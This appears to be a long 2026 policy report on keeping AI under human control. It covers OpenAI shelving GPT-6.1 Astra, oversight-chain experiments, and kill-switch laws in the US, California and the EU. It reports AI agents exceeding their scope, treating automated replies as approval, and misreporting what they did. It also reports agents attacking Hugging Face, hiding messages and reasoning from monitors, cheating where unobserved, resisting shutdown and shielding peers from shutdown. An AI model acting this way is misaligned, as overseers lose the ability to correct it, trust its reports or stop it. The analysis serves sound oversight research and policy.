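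Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply with the instruction to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. This was a poor answer to a request for authority because it gave the decision back to Astra. Under Oktenli's default of inaction, a missing or ambiguous answer would have counted as a refusal, and a gate would have enforced that refusal.

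AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have detected signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour in response. After reviewing transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI still thought it possible that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation. In its own incident in July, AISI had found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking challenge.

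### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day AISI published its results, OpenAI said it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model had also failed to disclose accurately what it had done.

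OpenAI has not published rates for these failures, so outsiders cannot compare them with AISI's figures. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off behind them. OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but the model also sometimes carried on without asking permission. Palisade's explanation for shutdown resistance involves the same conflict between finishing a task and following instructions.

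Not releasing a model is one of the easier ways to exercise authority over it, because the developer has time to examine the evidence and doesn't need the model to cooperate. But the developer has to be willing to give up revenue, and holding back the release doesn't protect against what the model does in internal use.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had recently resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. That restriction works whether or not the models have learned to respect limits.

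It is less clear that the new model respects them better. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report as saying that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as people intend. The new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising tests. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Matching GPT-6 Astra is a modest standard, because that model often exceeded its scope in AISI's simulations, and the signs that the new model recognises more tests make even that result harder to trust.

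## Weaker overseers of stronger systems

OpenAI's staff could study GPT-6.1 Astra before deciding not to release it, but nobody can review tens of thousands of working agents that way, so other AI systems do most of the checking. People then keep their authority only if the AI overseers apply the limits people set and people can find out when the overseers don't.

AI companies expect to delegate more supervision to AI as their models improve. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* quotes a 2023 statement by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of a safety team at OpenAI, that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". Leike, who now leads a safety team at Anthropic, hopes to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it well.

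The computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that such a model would be enough. He argued in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that an AI scientist would not solve the safety problem. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he added that waiting for AI to solve it is too risky, because companies keep deploying AI where more is at stake. But he thinks AI has arguably passed the point where human supervision could keep it safe, so he too relies on models to monitor other models.

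### A chain of trusted systems

Scalable oversight covers methods for weaker supervisors, human or AI, to judge the work of stronger systems. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two main lines of research. In one, AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge learns things it would otherwise miss. In the other, a weaker system judges or trains a stronger one directly.

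Developers could also link such checks into a chain. People check a system slightly more capable than themselves. Once they trust it, it checks a somewhat stronger system, which then checks an even stronger one. Each overseer is only slightly less capable than the system it checks, even if the last system is far more capable than the people who started the chain.

When each AI system oversees the next, people check only the first system themselves. If an overseer further along wrongly approves a system, that system becomes the next overseer, and every check after that depends on an overseer that nobody should trust.

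### Four games between overseers and stronger models

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how an overseer's chance of success depends on the gap in ability between it and the system it oversees. They had language models play four games in which the overseer, called the Guard, tries to stop the other system, called Houdini.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Guard's success at a 400-point gap |
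|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the one player secretly working against them | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must spot a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Monitors improve, escaping AIs mostly do not | 9.4% |

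Each model received two Elo ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. Elo ratings come from chess and convert a difference in skill into a chance of winning:

> Guard's chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) ÷ 400))

A Guard with the same rating as the Houdini wins half of its games. A Guard rated 200 points lower wins 24%, one 400 points lower wins 9%, and one 800 points lower wins 1%.

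The 400-point gap in the table is a gap in general ability, which Engels and colleagues measured using Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. By the same formula, a model with a 400-point lead would win about 91% of votes. Its lead in a particular game may be larger or smaller. In noughts and crosses, for example, extra intelligence doesn't help once both players play perfectly.

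Debate has the highest success rate, but its 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. Random play almost never wins the other three games. All four figures assume the best possible number of links between the first overseer and the strongest system, and the chain still fails about nine times in ten in the three games other than debate.

Engels and colleagues conclude that a good oversight task gives the overseer an advantage from the start and rewards intelligence more in the overseer than in the system it checks. Backdoor Code meets only the first condition, because reviewers start ahead but stronger Houdinis catch up. The stronger models were better at writing flawed programs that otherwise worked, but no better at hiding the flaws, which makes the result less alarming than it sounds.

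### When many small steps help

Whether a chain beats a single check depends mainly on how a Guard does against a Houdini of equal general ability. Suppose the strongest system is 1,000 points above the first overseer, and both sides gain one point in the game for each point of general ability. The formula then gives these chances that every link holds:

| Links in the chain | Guard has no advantage at equal ability | Guard has an 800-point advantage at equal ability |
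|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 72% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 86% |
| 10 | 0.004% | 84% |

When the Guards have a large advantage, shorter steps make each check so much easier that the whole chain becomes more reliable, up to six links. Beyond six, each new link adds more risk than it removes. Without an advantage, each Guard is more likely to lose than to win even when the steps are short, so adding links only makes the chain more likely to fail.

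The best number of links increased with the capability gap in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where Guards gained more from general ability. In Backdoor Code, a second link helped only when the gap was moderate. At larger gaps, a single link was the best choice, though it seldom worked.

Leike argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that small steps also help outside the laboratory, because models improve gradually and developers can improve their safeguards along with them. This works only if each new overseer is ready before the next model arrives.

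### From the games to real systems

The percentages are poor forecasts for real systems. Engels and colleagues measured single checks and calculated the results for chains from those, so they did not observe how an error at one link affects the next. They told models to deceive instead of training them to, and used older models such as GPT-4o. In Debate, they assumed that the two debaters would stay opposed, although capable debaters might cooperate to mislead the judge. In Wargames, another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated events and decided whether the AI had escaped, so the result depends partly on how that model tends to narrate events.

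Real overseers also have help that the Guards lacked, such as permission gates that limit the harm from a missed action. The results are better evidence of the direction of effects than of their size. They suggest that a wider capability gap usually hurts the overseer's performance, and that the choice of task can matter as much as the overseer's ability.

The games also don't test whether an AI overseer will try to do its job, because every Guard had instructions to. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's reviewing model did well in trials after the Hugging Face attack, but Gemini 3 Flash almost always protected a familiar AI system from shutdown, and no agent in the July attack alerted a person.

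Those agents were not serving as overseers, and a monitor with clear instructions to report might behave better. Still, the results are a reason to test whether an overseer will report its peers' violations, separately from whether it can recognise them.

### Ten links and a shared flaw

A chain of oversight can be unreliable even when each link is reliable. If each link holds with probability 0.95 and failures are independent, the chance that ten links all hold is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Even 95% is demanding, because by the Elo formula the overseer needs a lead of about 510 points in the oversight task over a system that is more capable in general.

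The risk also returns with each new generation of models. Engels and colleagues propose measuring a control half-life, the time until the chance of having kept control falls to 50%, assuming that any failure is permanent. With a 5% risk per generation, the half-life would be between 13 and 14 generations, or a little over two years if a new generation arrived every two months.

These calculations assume that overseers make mistakes independently of one another. But overseers trained by one company on similar data are likely to share blind spots. In a plain chain, this raises the chance that every link holds. If all ten overseers failed on the same occasions, the chain would hold 95% of the time instead of 60%, although every link would fail at once the rest of the time.

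Shared flaws do their damage when a company relies on backups. Suppose it adds a second overseer at each of the ten links, also with a 5% failure rate, so that a link fails only if both overseers do:

| When the first overseer fails, the second also fails | Failure rate per link | All ten links hold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time (independent) | 0.25% | 98% |
| Half the time | 2.5% | 78% |
| Every time | 5% | 60% |

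In the last row, the company has paid for ten extra overseers and gained nothing. To discover this, it would have to compare the cases that each overseer missed. Testing them separately would not reveal the problem, because each would be right 95% of the time in every row.

One way to reduce shared flaws is to use overseers from different developers. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist Naam (2026) wants the whole AI community to use "each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". William Overman and Mohsen Bayati of Stanford have proposed a framework in which pools of human or AI supervisors oversee a model they do not fully trust, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Blueprint for Keeping Humans in Control of AI*.

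A rival's model should not share faults specific to one company's training, but it may still make many of the same mistakes, because developers train their models on much the same public text and use similar methods. Naam says he would reconsider his preference for many AIs if he believed a single model could pose a material risk of extinction.

### Reasoning that becomes harder to read

A weaker reviewer can often check a stronger system because it sees the system's reasoning as well as its actions. Similarly, a teacher can mark a difficult proof more easily than write one if the pupil shows the working. METR could establish what the agents at Hugging Face were trying to do because their reasoning text mostly revealed it.

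That advantage is shrinking. GPT-6 Astra was close to being able to hide messages in ordinary-looking text, according to *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. It could also obscure much of its reasoning, but only when it expected the reader to suspect it of wrongdoing. In OpenAI's tests, the later GPT-6.2 Astra was sometimes better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

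A model that obscures its reasoning selectively is worse than one that does so at random, because it hides the reasoning in the cases that matter most. If the obscurity were random, reviewers could measure how much they were missing. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of violations when it can follow the reasoning and 30% when it sees only the actions. If the reasoning is clear in 95% of all runs but in only half of the runs with violations, the reviewer catches 60% of violations. Staff who sampled ordinary runs would see clear reasoning nearly every time.

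The same newsletter issue describes Astra as better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol in everyday use, but warns that Astra will not cheat where it expects to be caught. If both are true, good behaviour under observation is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Training may add to the problem. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, argued in lectures in late 2026 that current training produces models that want high scores. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says that penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly. A developer that penalises whatever its monitor catches therefore risks training the model to satisfy the monitor. Alerts would fall whether the model had become more honest or harder to catch.

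Researchers hope eventually to rely less on what a model writes. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that much of the leading safety work is on interpretability, the attempt to understand how powerful models think. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reports that methods for examining a model's internal workings can now handle commercial models, but that they identify individual features and do not yet explain whole decisions.

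### Checks that fail together

Rost directs an organisation that studies how people might govern AI far more capable than themselves. His April 2026 paper compares a hypothetical superintelligence holding limited public authority with institutions that already hold power over people who know less than they do.

A central bank is one such institution. Even if it explains its decisions badly, legislators can still question its governors and later replace them. Openness, the duty to answer questions and the threat of dismissal are independent checks, so if one is weak, the others still work. They are independent because legislators, helped by staff economists, can judge for themselves whether the bank is meeting its inflation target.

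Rost argues that this independence disappears once one party is far more capable. Overseers can't use published reasons they can't follow or answers they can't evaluate. They still have the power to dismiss the system, but they don't know when to use it, and the system may be able to evade it. All three checks weaken together because they depend on overseers' ability to judge the system independently.

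This argument comes from political theory, and nobody has observed the case it describes. Rost considers the objection that his standards come from democratic theory and were bound to condemn a ruler nobody can understand. He replies that existing institutions get varied results under the same standards, since central banks largely pass and an algorithm used in criminal sentencing partly fails. This defends the standards, but his main conclusion is still partly true by definition, because he calls a gap "radical" when overseers can no longer judge well enough for the checks to work.

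The argument is still useful because it shows which safeguards a company should not count as independent. A company might have a human reviewer read an AI monitor's summary, a committee review the human's decisions, and an auditor interview the committee. If none of them can assess the original action, all three checks depend on the monitor, while a cap on daily payments does not.

Rost suggests that several AI systems checking one another might preserve some independence, which could reduce the danger of relying on a single system. But people would still need to tell whether the systems were checking one another or had begun to cooperate, and Rost expects people to lose this kind of judgement. In a comment on CACM's *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, a reader objects more bluntly that those who are governed should not also govern.

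### Whether monitors can keep their edge

Barak is more hopeful about AI overseers. In March 2026 he said that perhaps the best news in AI safety was that models showed no very significant scheming or collusion, so developers could use them to monitor other models. He warned that people must keep checking whether this remains true, because it would be hard even to measure whether scheming models were aligned.

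That condition already looks less secure, because four months later about 700 of OpenAI's agents cooperated in an attack. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* takes a middle position. It argues that known control methods would have prevented the attack, and it is cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capability if companies invest enough in it.

Late in 2026 Barak set out what keeping pace would require. In Mowshowitz's summary, people would use AI monitoring to stay in control and keep aligned AI ahead of misaligned AI, then use that lead to keep misaligned systems too weak to endanger the world. The plan could work without perfect training, since some misaligned systems could exist without causing a catastrophe. But it depends on the lead lasting, and Barak says that on the current path it won't.

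Mowshowitz called the post excellent of its type, but replied that even this plan would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. An overseer that starts 500 points ahead in its task succeeds about 95% of the time. If the systems it checks gain 40 points a month while it gains 20, its lead shrinks steadily, and its success rate falls to 82% after a year and 50% after 25 months.

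In principle, speeding up progress in oversight would work as well as slowing progress in capability. General progress also helps overseers, who gained more from it than their opponents did in three of the four games. But a better model becomes a better overseer only after people have established that they can trust it, and the experiments needed to do so take just as long when the next model is ready. Companies also have a commercial reason to cut those experiments short.

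A cap would also slow the overseers if developers build them from the same models. It would help mainly if people used the extra time to test each link before relying on it. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to stop later, when stopping matters more.

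## Laws that would let governments order an AI system shut down

A company with doubts about its AI system may still keep it running because the system earns money or the warning is ambiguous. An emergency shutdown order, often called a kill switch, would let a government make that decision instead. Politicians in Washington and California proposed such powers in 2026, but neither legislature had passed them by early December. An existing European Union law will require a stop function starting in December 2027.

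| | US bill (H.R. 9917) | California recommendations | EU AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop the system | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials, if the developer can't or won't act | The person overseeing the system where it is in use |
| When | After a serious incident | When a catastrophe is imminent or people may lose control | During use |
| Deadline for telling the government | 15 days | 48 hours, or 24 if a catastrophe is imminent | None in this article |
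| Status | In committee | Not yet law | Law, with the duty postponed |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main U.S. federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

The bill would cover only large commercial developers and operators. The AI system must have been developed using computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), through its cybersecurity agency, would update these definitions annually.

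Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, DHS would have to require each covered company to maintain the ability to stop the model producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. DHS would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. Four kinds count:

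- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that such an incident had occurred. The company would have to confirm that it had complied, and DHS would have to verify this with an audit or inspection.

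DHS could fine a company up to $2 million a day for violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The smallest covered company takes in about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger fine would quickly ruin it. But a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so defying an order for a week would cost it about one day's revenue. DHS could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to intervene.

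One clause could weaken the duty to keep a working shutdown mechanism. Under it, a technical defect that would otherwise be a violation isn't one if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a faulty report, but the clause might also cover a shutdown mechanism that fails when DHS orders its use.

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January; otherwise, someone will have to reintroduce it. President Trump, who opposes binding AI rules, could veto it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, podcast host Rob Wiblin sees signs that kill switches might attract enough support in both parties to override a veto, but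 says this is uncertain.

### An escape that began inside a test

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but Broadband Breakfast gives two reasons why the bill might not have covered the attack. The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a test. It also applies only to systems that companies offer to others, and OpenAI had not released the research model that most of the agents used.

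Timing may explain the mismatch. The available text was printed on 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so the sponsors probably didn't draft it with that attack in mind.

DHS could argue that the attack was covered anyway. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and agents that had broken into another company's servers were no longer in one. Some of the agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could answer that the agents were working on their test tasks throughout.

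Exempting tests from reporting makes sense because testers deliberately provoke models into hiding things or resisting shutdown, and a company that had to report each time a tester succeeded might test less. Congress could avoid discouraging tests and still require a report as soon as a test affects a system the company has no permission to use.

The gap for unreleased models is harder to justify. Developers often use their most capable models internally before selling them, and a model can attack another company before it earns any revenue. A rule based on capability or internet access would cover that risk better than one based on sales.

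### California's order and recommendations

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a prompt and full shutdown. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

In 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in urgent cases, according to the National Law Review. But the bar for what companies must report is high, according to CalMatters reporting in Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

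After the attacks by AI agents that summer, Newsom reconsidered the kill switch. His executive order of 18 September 2026 gave state agencies until 16 November to report on whether one was feasible, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026), but it did not impose one. He also asked them how to widen incident reporting to include losses of control.

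California's Government Operations Agency consulted four outside experts and produced *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Governor Newsom released on 18 November. Under the proposals, summarised in the Governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, independent bodies would test models throughout their development, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

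The developer would have the first duty to contain a dangerous system, and the state could step in only if the developer "cannot or will not" do so, according to Saxena in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control. Unlike DHS under the federal bill, they would not have to wait for an incident.

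A shutdown order would take effect immediately and stay in force during an appeal unless the developer persuaded a court to suspend it, so a company could not keep its system running for weeks just by filing a challenge. The federal bill has a similar rule for when a company asks DHS to reconsider.

The California agency also wants to require developers to prepare procedures with their cloud providers for halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. To check in advance that a shutdown would work, independent experts would periodically test these procedures and whether a model could resist shutdown or copy its components elsewhere, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Knight Capital's accident shows why outside tests matter, because the company had passed its own compliance review beforehand.

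Testers have to be willing to fail the companies that hire them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel therefore suggested that officials consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own.

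Under another proposal, companies would disclose how much computing power they devote to automated AI research, in which AI develops more powerful AI, and the state could cap it if the risk became catastrophic. The agency does not recommend an immediate cap. AI Special Session's *Newsom* argues that the danger may become clear too late for the state to act. A power held in reserve does have that weakness, but officials could at least see from the disclosures how fast the research was growing.

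None of this is law. Newsom wanted legislators to act within 30 days, before he leaves office, but the new legislature was due to meet only briefly on 7 December and then adjourn until 4 January. The legislative expert Chris Micheli considered an earlier special session unlikely, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with legislators on "real shutdown authority".

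Newsom planned another executive order that would let agencies prepare to implement the new laws before they pass (Wolffe, 2026).

California is also using the courts. KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) describes a state lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. A judgment might make developers more careful, but it would come long after the attack.

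### The EU's stop function

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or run critical infrastructure, so that the people using them can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to override a system's output or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure".

Requiring a "safe state" is better than only requiring a system to stop. Switching off a system that controls a chemical plant could cause the accident the operator wanted to prevent, so the designer has to plan what happens after shutdown.

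Article 14 also requires oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and context. This supports the claim that control must become more explicit as autonomy grows, although developers and users must work out the details. Regulators can order systems off the market under other parts of the Act, but this is usually slower than using the stop button, which Article 14 does not give officials the power to do.

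The article was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July postponed this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, such as machinery, that other EU safety laws cover.

### Reporting deadlines and the timing condition

A government order adds steps to the timing condition, because officials usually depend on the company to tell them about the danger:

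> company's detection time + reporting time + officials' decision time + time to carry out the order < time to irreversible harm

Suppose a company detects a problem in one hour and uses the full reporting period, officials take six hours to decide, and the shutdown takes one hour. The process would take 32 hours with a 24-hour deadline, 56 hours with a 48-hour deadline and more than 15 days under the federal bill. By comparison, an agent at Hugging Face shared stolen credentials 26 minutes after the first leak.

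Even the shortest deadline would have been too slow to protect those credentials once the attack had started, but earlier reports might have helped prevent the attack. OpenAI's staff recognised on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service. If that had counted as a reportable incident, a 48-hour deadline would have required a report by 7 July, four days before the attack, whereas a 15-day deadline would have allowed OpenAI to wait until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

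Shorter deadlines also have drawbacks. A company may not understand an incident after 48 hours, and writing a report for officials takes staff time away from investigating the fault. Requiring a short first notice and a fuller report later would reduce these problems.

A broad definition of an incident can also overload officials with reports. Under H.R. 9917, a loss of control includes pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that might cover an agent that cheats on a routine programming job. Anthropic's staff review about 50 cases a week. If one in ten qualified, that company alone would send DHS about 260 reports a year, and an urgent report might wait behind many minor ones.

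Companies can stop a system as soon as they detect a problem, without waiting for a government order or a reporting deadline. A government order matters when a company has failed to act, and by then some harm may already be irreversible.

The law therefore needs automatic limits that work before officials know about a problem. Financial regulation already has such limits. Under the Market Access Rule, brokers' software blocks bad orders, and the SEC punishes brokers whose controls fall short.

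An AI law could require permission checks for powerful agents, limits on what they can spend or change, and an automatic pause when nobody answers a serious alert. OpenAI has already set its staff a similar target, but a legal duty would also bind competitors that found such pauses too expensive.

An official order is better suited to keeping a system off. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents escaped again within hours. Deciding whether a system has been repaired well enough to restart is much less urgent than stopping an attack, so officials could take a few days and ask outside experts. The main downside of waiting would be delayed work.

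### What a shutdown has to reach

An order to shut down a commercial AI model may apply to thousands of copies running in many places, and stopping them requires several different actions.

Training runs are among the easier things to shut down, because a developer can halt the computers and resume later from a saved version. A shutdown order still has to mention them, since agents with tools can cause harm during training. California's recommendations specifically cover training, while H.R. 9917 lists stopping output and cutting off access but covers training only by implication, under the general power to shut the system down.

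Copies in the cloud are harder to track. A developer may use data centres that several other companies own, and a cloud provider may sell access to the same model through its own service. The developer therefore needs an up-to-date list of every copy and someone at each provider who can stop the copies there. In July, OpenAI had trouble finding every version of its research model, even though it had not released the model.

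A cloud provider can also stop copies of an AI system if the developer's controls have failed, so California's plan to prepare procedures with these providers is useful. If the law applied only to the developer, a provider might hesitate to disconnect a customer without a legal order addressed to it.

AI agents running in customers' systems usually stop making decisions when they lose access to the model. But by then they may have scheduled payments, created new passwords or started ordinary programs that keep running without the model. Some software also switches automatically to another company's model and continues the task. H.R. 9917 would require the developer to notify affected users as far as practicable, but each customer would still have to find and undo what its agents had set up.

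A developer cannot shut down copies of its model that other people have downloaded. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, even after the company shuts down its own service. California officials acknowledge that it is difficult to disable models already running on independent servers, according to Al Bayan.

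Once a model's weights are published, governments lose most of their power to stop it. A government could order known hosts to remove the model, but it could not find every private copy. Whether to allow publication is therefore the last decision that officials can fully enforce. The federal bill may not cover that decision either, because a company that publishes weights without offering its own hosted service might not count as a covered entity.

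In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), a paper for the think tank RAND, Michael Vermeer studied an extreme version of this problem, in which a rogue AI has spread across the world's computers. He considered disabling electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, shutting down the global internet, and using specialised AI to fight the rogue system, and found that these tools might not be effective.

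Each of these options has obvious problems. An electromagnetic pulse strong enough to disable data centres could also disable hospitals and power grids. No single authority can turn off the internet, and copies of an AI could keep running on disconnected computers. A specialised AI able to hunt down another would need dependable controls of its own. The study gives strong reasons to stop a system before it spreads, but it barely addresses how likely that spread is.

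A shutdown affects every service that relies on the model. If a hospital uses it to schedule staff, officials have to weigh the danger from the model against the danger of suddenly leaving the hospital unable to fill its shifts. Under H.R. 9917, DHS would consider such disruption and the use of backup systems.

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) suggests that this difficulty will grow. It describes a future in which people depend on so many automated systems that they could not recover if those systems failed together. Officials might then have a working switch but be unable to use it without causing unacceptable harm.

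Regular practice could keep the effects of a shutdown manageable. If a hospital runs without its AI scheduler for one day every few months, its staff will learn which tasks they can no longer do without it. The test is inconvenient, but much less disruptive than finding out during an emergency.

### Who decides, what stops and when

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers want kill switches without making clear who would use them, what they would turn off and when that would be justified. They call this uncertainty dangerous. The proposals do answer some of these questions, but the answers create other problems.

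A government order can stop more than officials intended. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

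Officials have better options when companies can disable one capability or one group of accounts. H.R. 9917 would promote these narrower controls, and California's recommendations call for the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. Both are good ways to avoid excessive orders, provided that companies build the controls before an emergency.

It is harder to decide how much evidence officials should need. Suppose that a week-long shutdown would cost a developer $1 billion and its customers another $1 billion. Ignoring other effects, the order is worthwhile if:

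> probability of the harm × damage prevented > $2 billion

If the shutdown would prevent $4 billion in damage, officials should be at least 50% sure that the harm would otherwise happen. If it would prevent $100 billion in damage, 2% is enough. California's requirement for compelling evidence might rule out an order in the second case, even though the order would be worth its cost on average. But a law that allowed shutdowns on a 2% risk would make it easy to justify almost any order, because nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely.

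Narrower measures ease this conflict. Disabling one capability might cost $20 million, so even a small chance of a large disaster would justify it. Officials could disable a capability on limited evidence and require stronger evidence for a full shutdown.

A government could also use the power to punish a company it dislikes. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests this is a realistic worry. Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary would have to consult two other officials, but they serve the same president. A company could ask DHS to reconsider, but the request would fail if DHS didn't answer within five days.

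Courts offer a more independent check. Under the federal bill, a company could challenge an order in a federal appeals court within 60 days, and the Secretary would have to explain the order to Congress. California's proposal would require officials to lift an order once the danger had passed, and its Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate afterwards. As a further safeguard, every order could expire after a few days unless a judge renewed it. Officials could still issue the first order quickly, but it would be much harder for them to keep a system shut down for long without justification.

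Officials may also fail to order a shutdown when they should. Trump has dismissed fears about AI as a hoax, and his Secretary of Homeland Security would hold the federal power to do so. Separate state authority would help in that case, because states could order a shutdown even if federal officials were reluctant.

States might lose that authority. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, another bill in Congress, would have stopped states from adding new duties for AI developers on audits, transparency and incident reporting. One of the bill's sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin thinks a court challenge is a bigger risk to California's plan than Congress.

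Two authorities can also issue contradictory orders. If California ordered a company to shut down a model that the Pentagon was using, the company might have to break either the state order or the contract terms that Trump's June memorandum requires. A court could eventually decide which took priority, but an emergency may not leave time for that. The Tupolev crew that received conflicting instructions over Überlingen in 2002 had 36 seconds before the collision. Legislators would need to decide in advance which order takes priority and who can direct the company while a dispute is being resolved.

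## OpenAI's proposed cap on superintelligence and the dispute over handing control to AI

OpenAI has proposed a limit that would keep companies from building AI so much more capable than people that no one could control it. The limit would apply earlier than a shutdown order, which can stop only a system that already exists. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November 2026, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

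OpenAI proposes limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, which could change as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. It also proposes that a company should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each capability threshold. The main test for the first threshold would be monitorability, meaning how reliably people can tell what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

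The limits would apply even to AI whose goals match people's. Altman and Brockman concede that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The off-switch game showed one way this could happen, since a machine that wants only what is best for a person may still bypass the switch if it is certain enough of what that is. A developer that solved alignment would therefore still need another reason to believe that people were in charge.

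### Perplexity as a measure of capability

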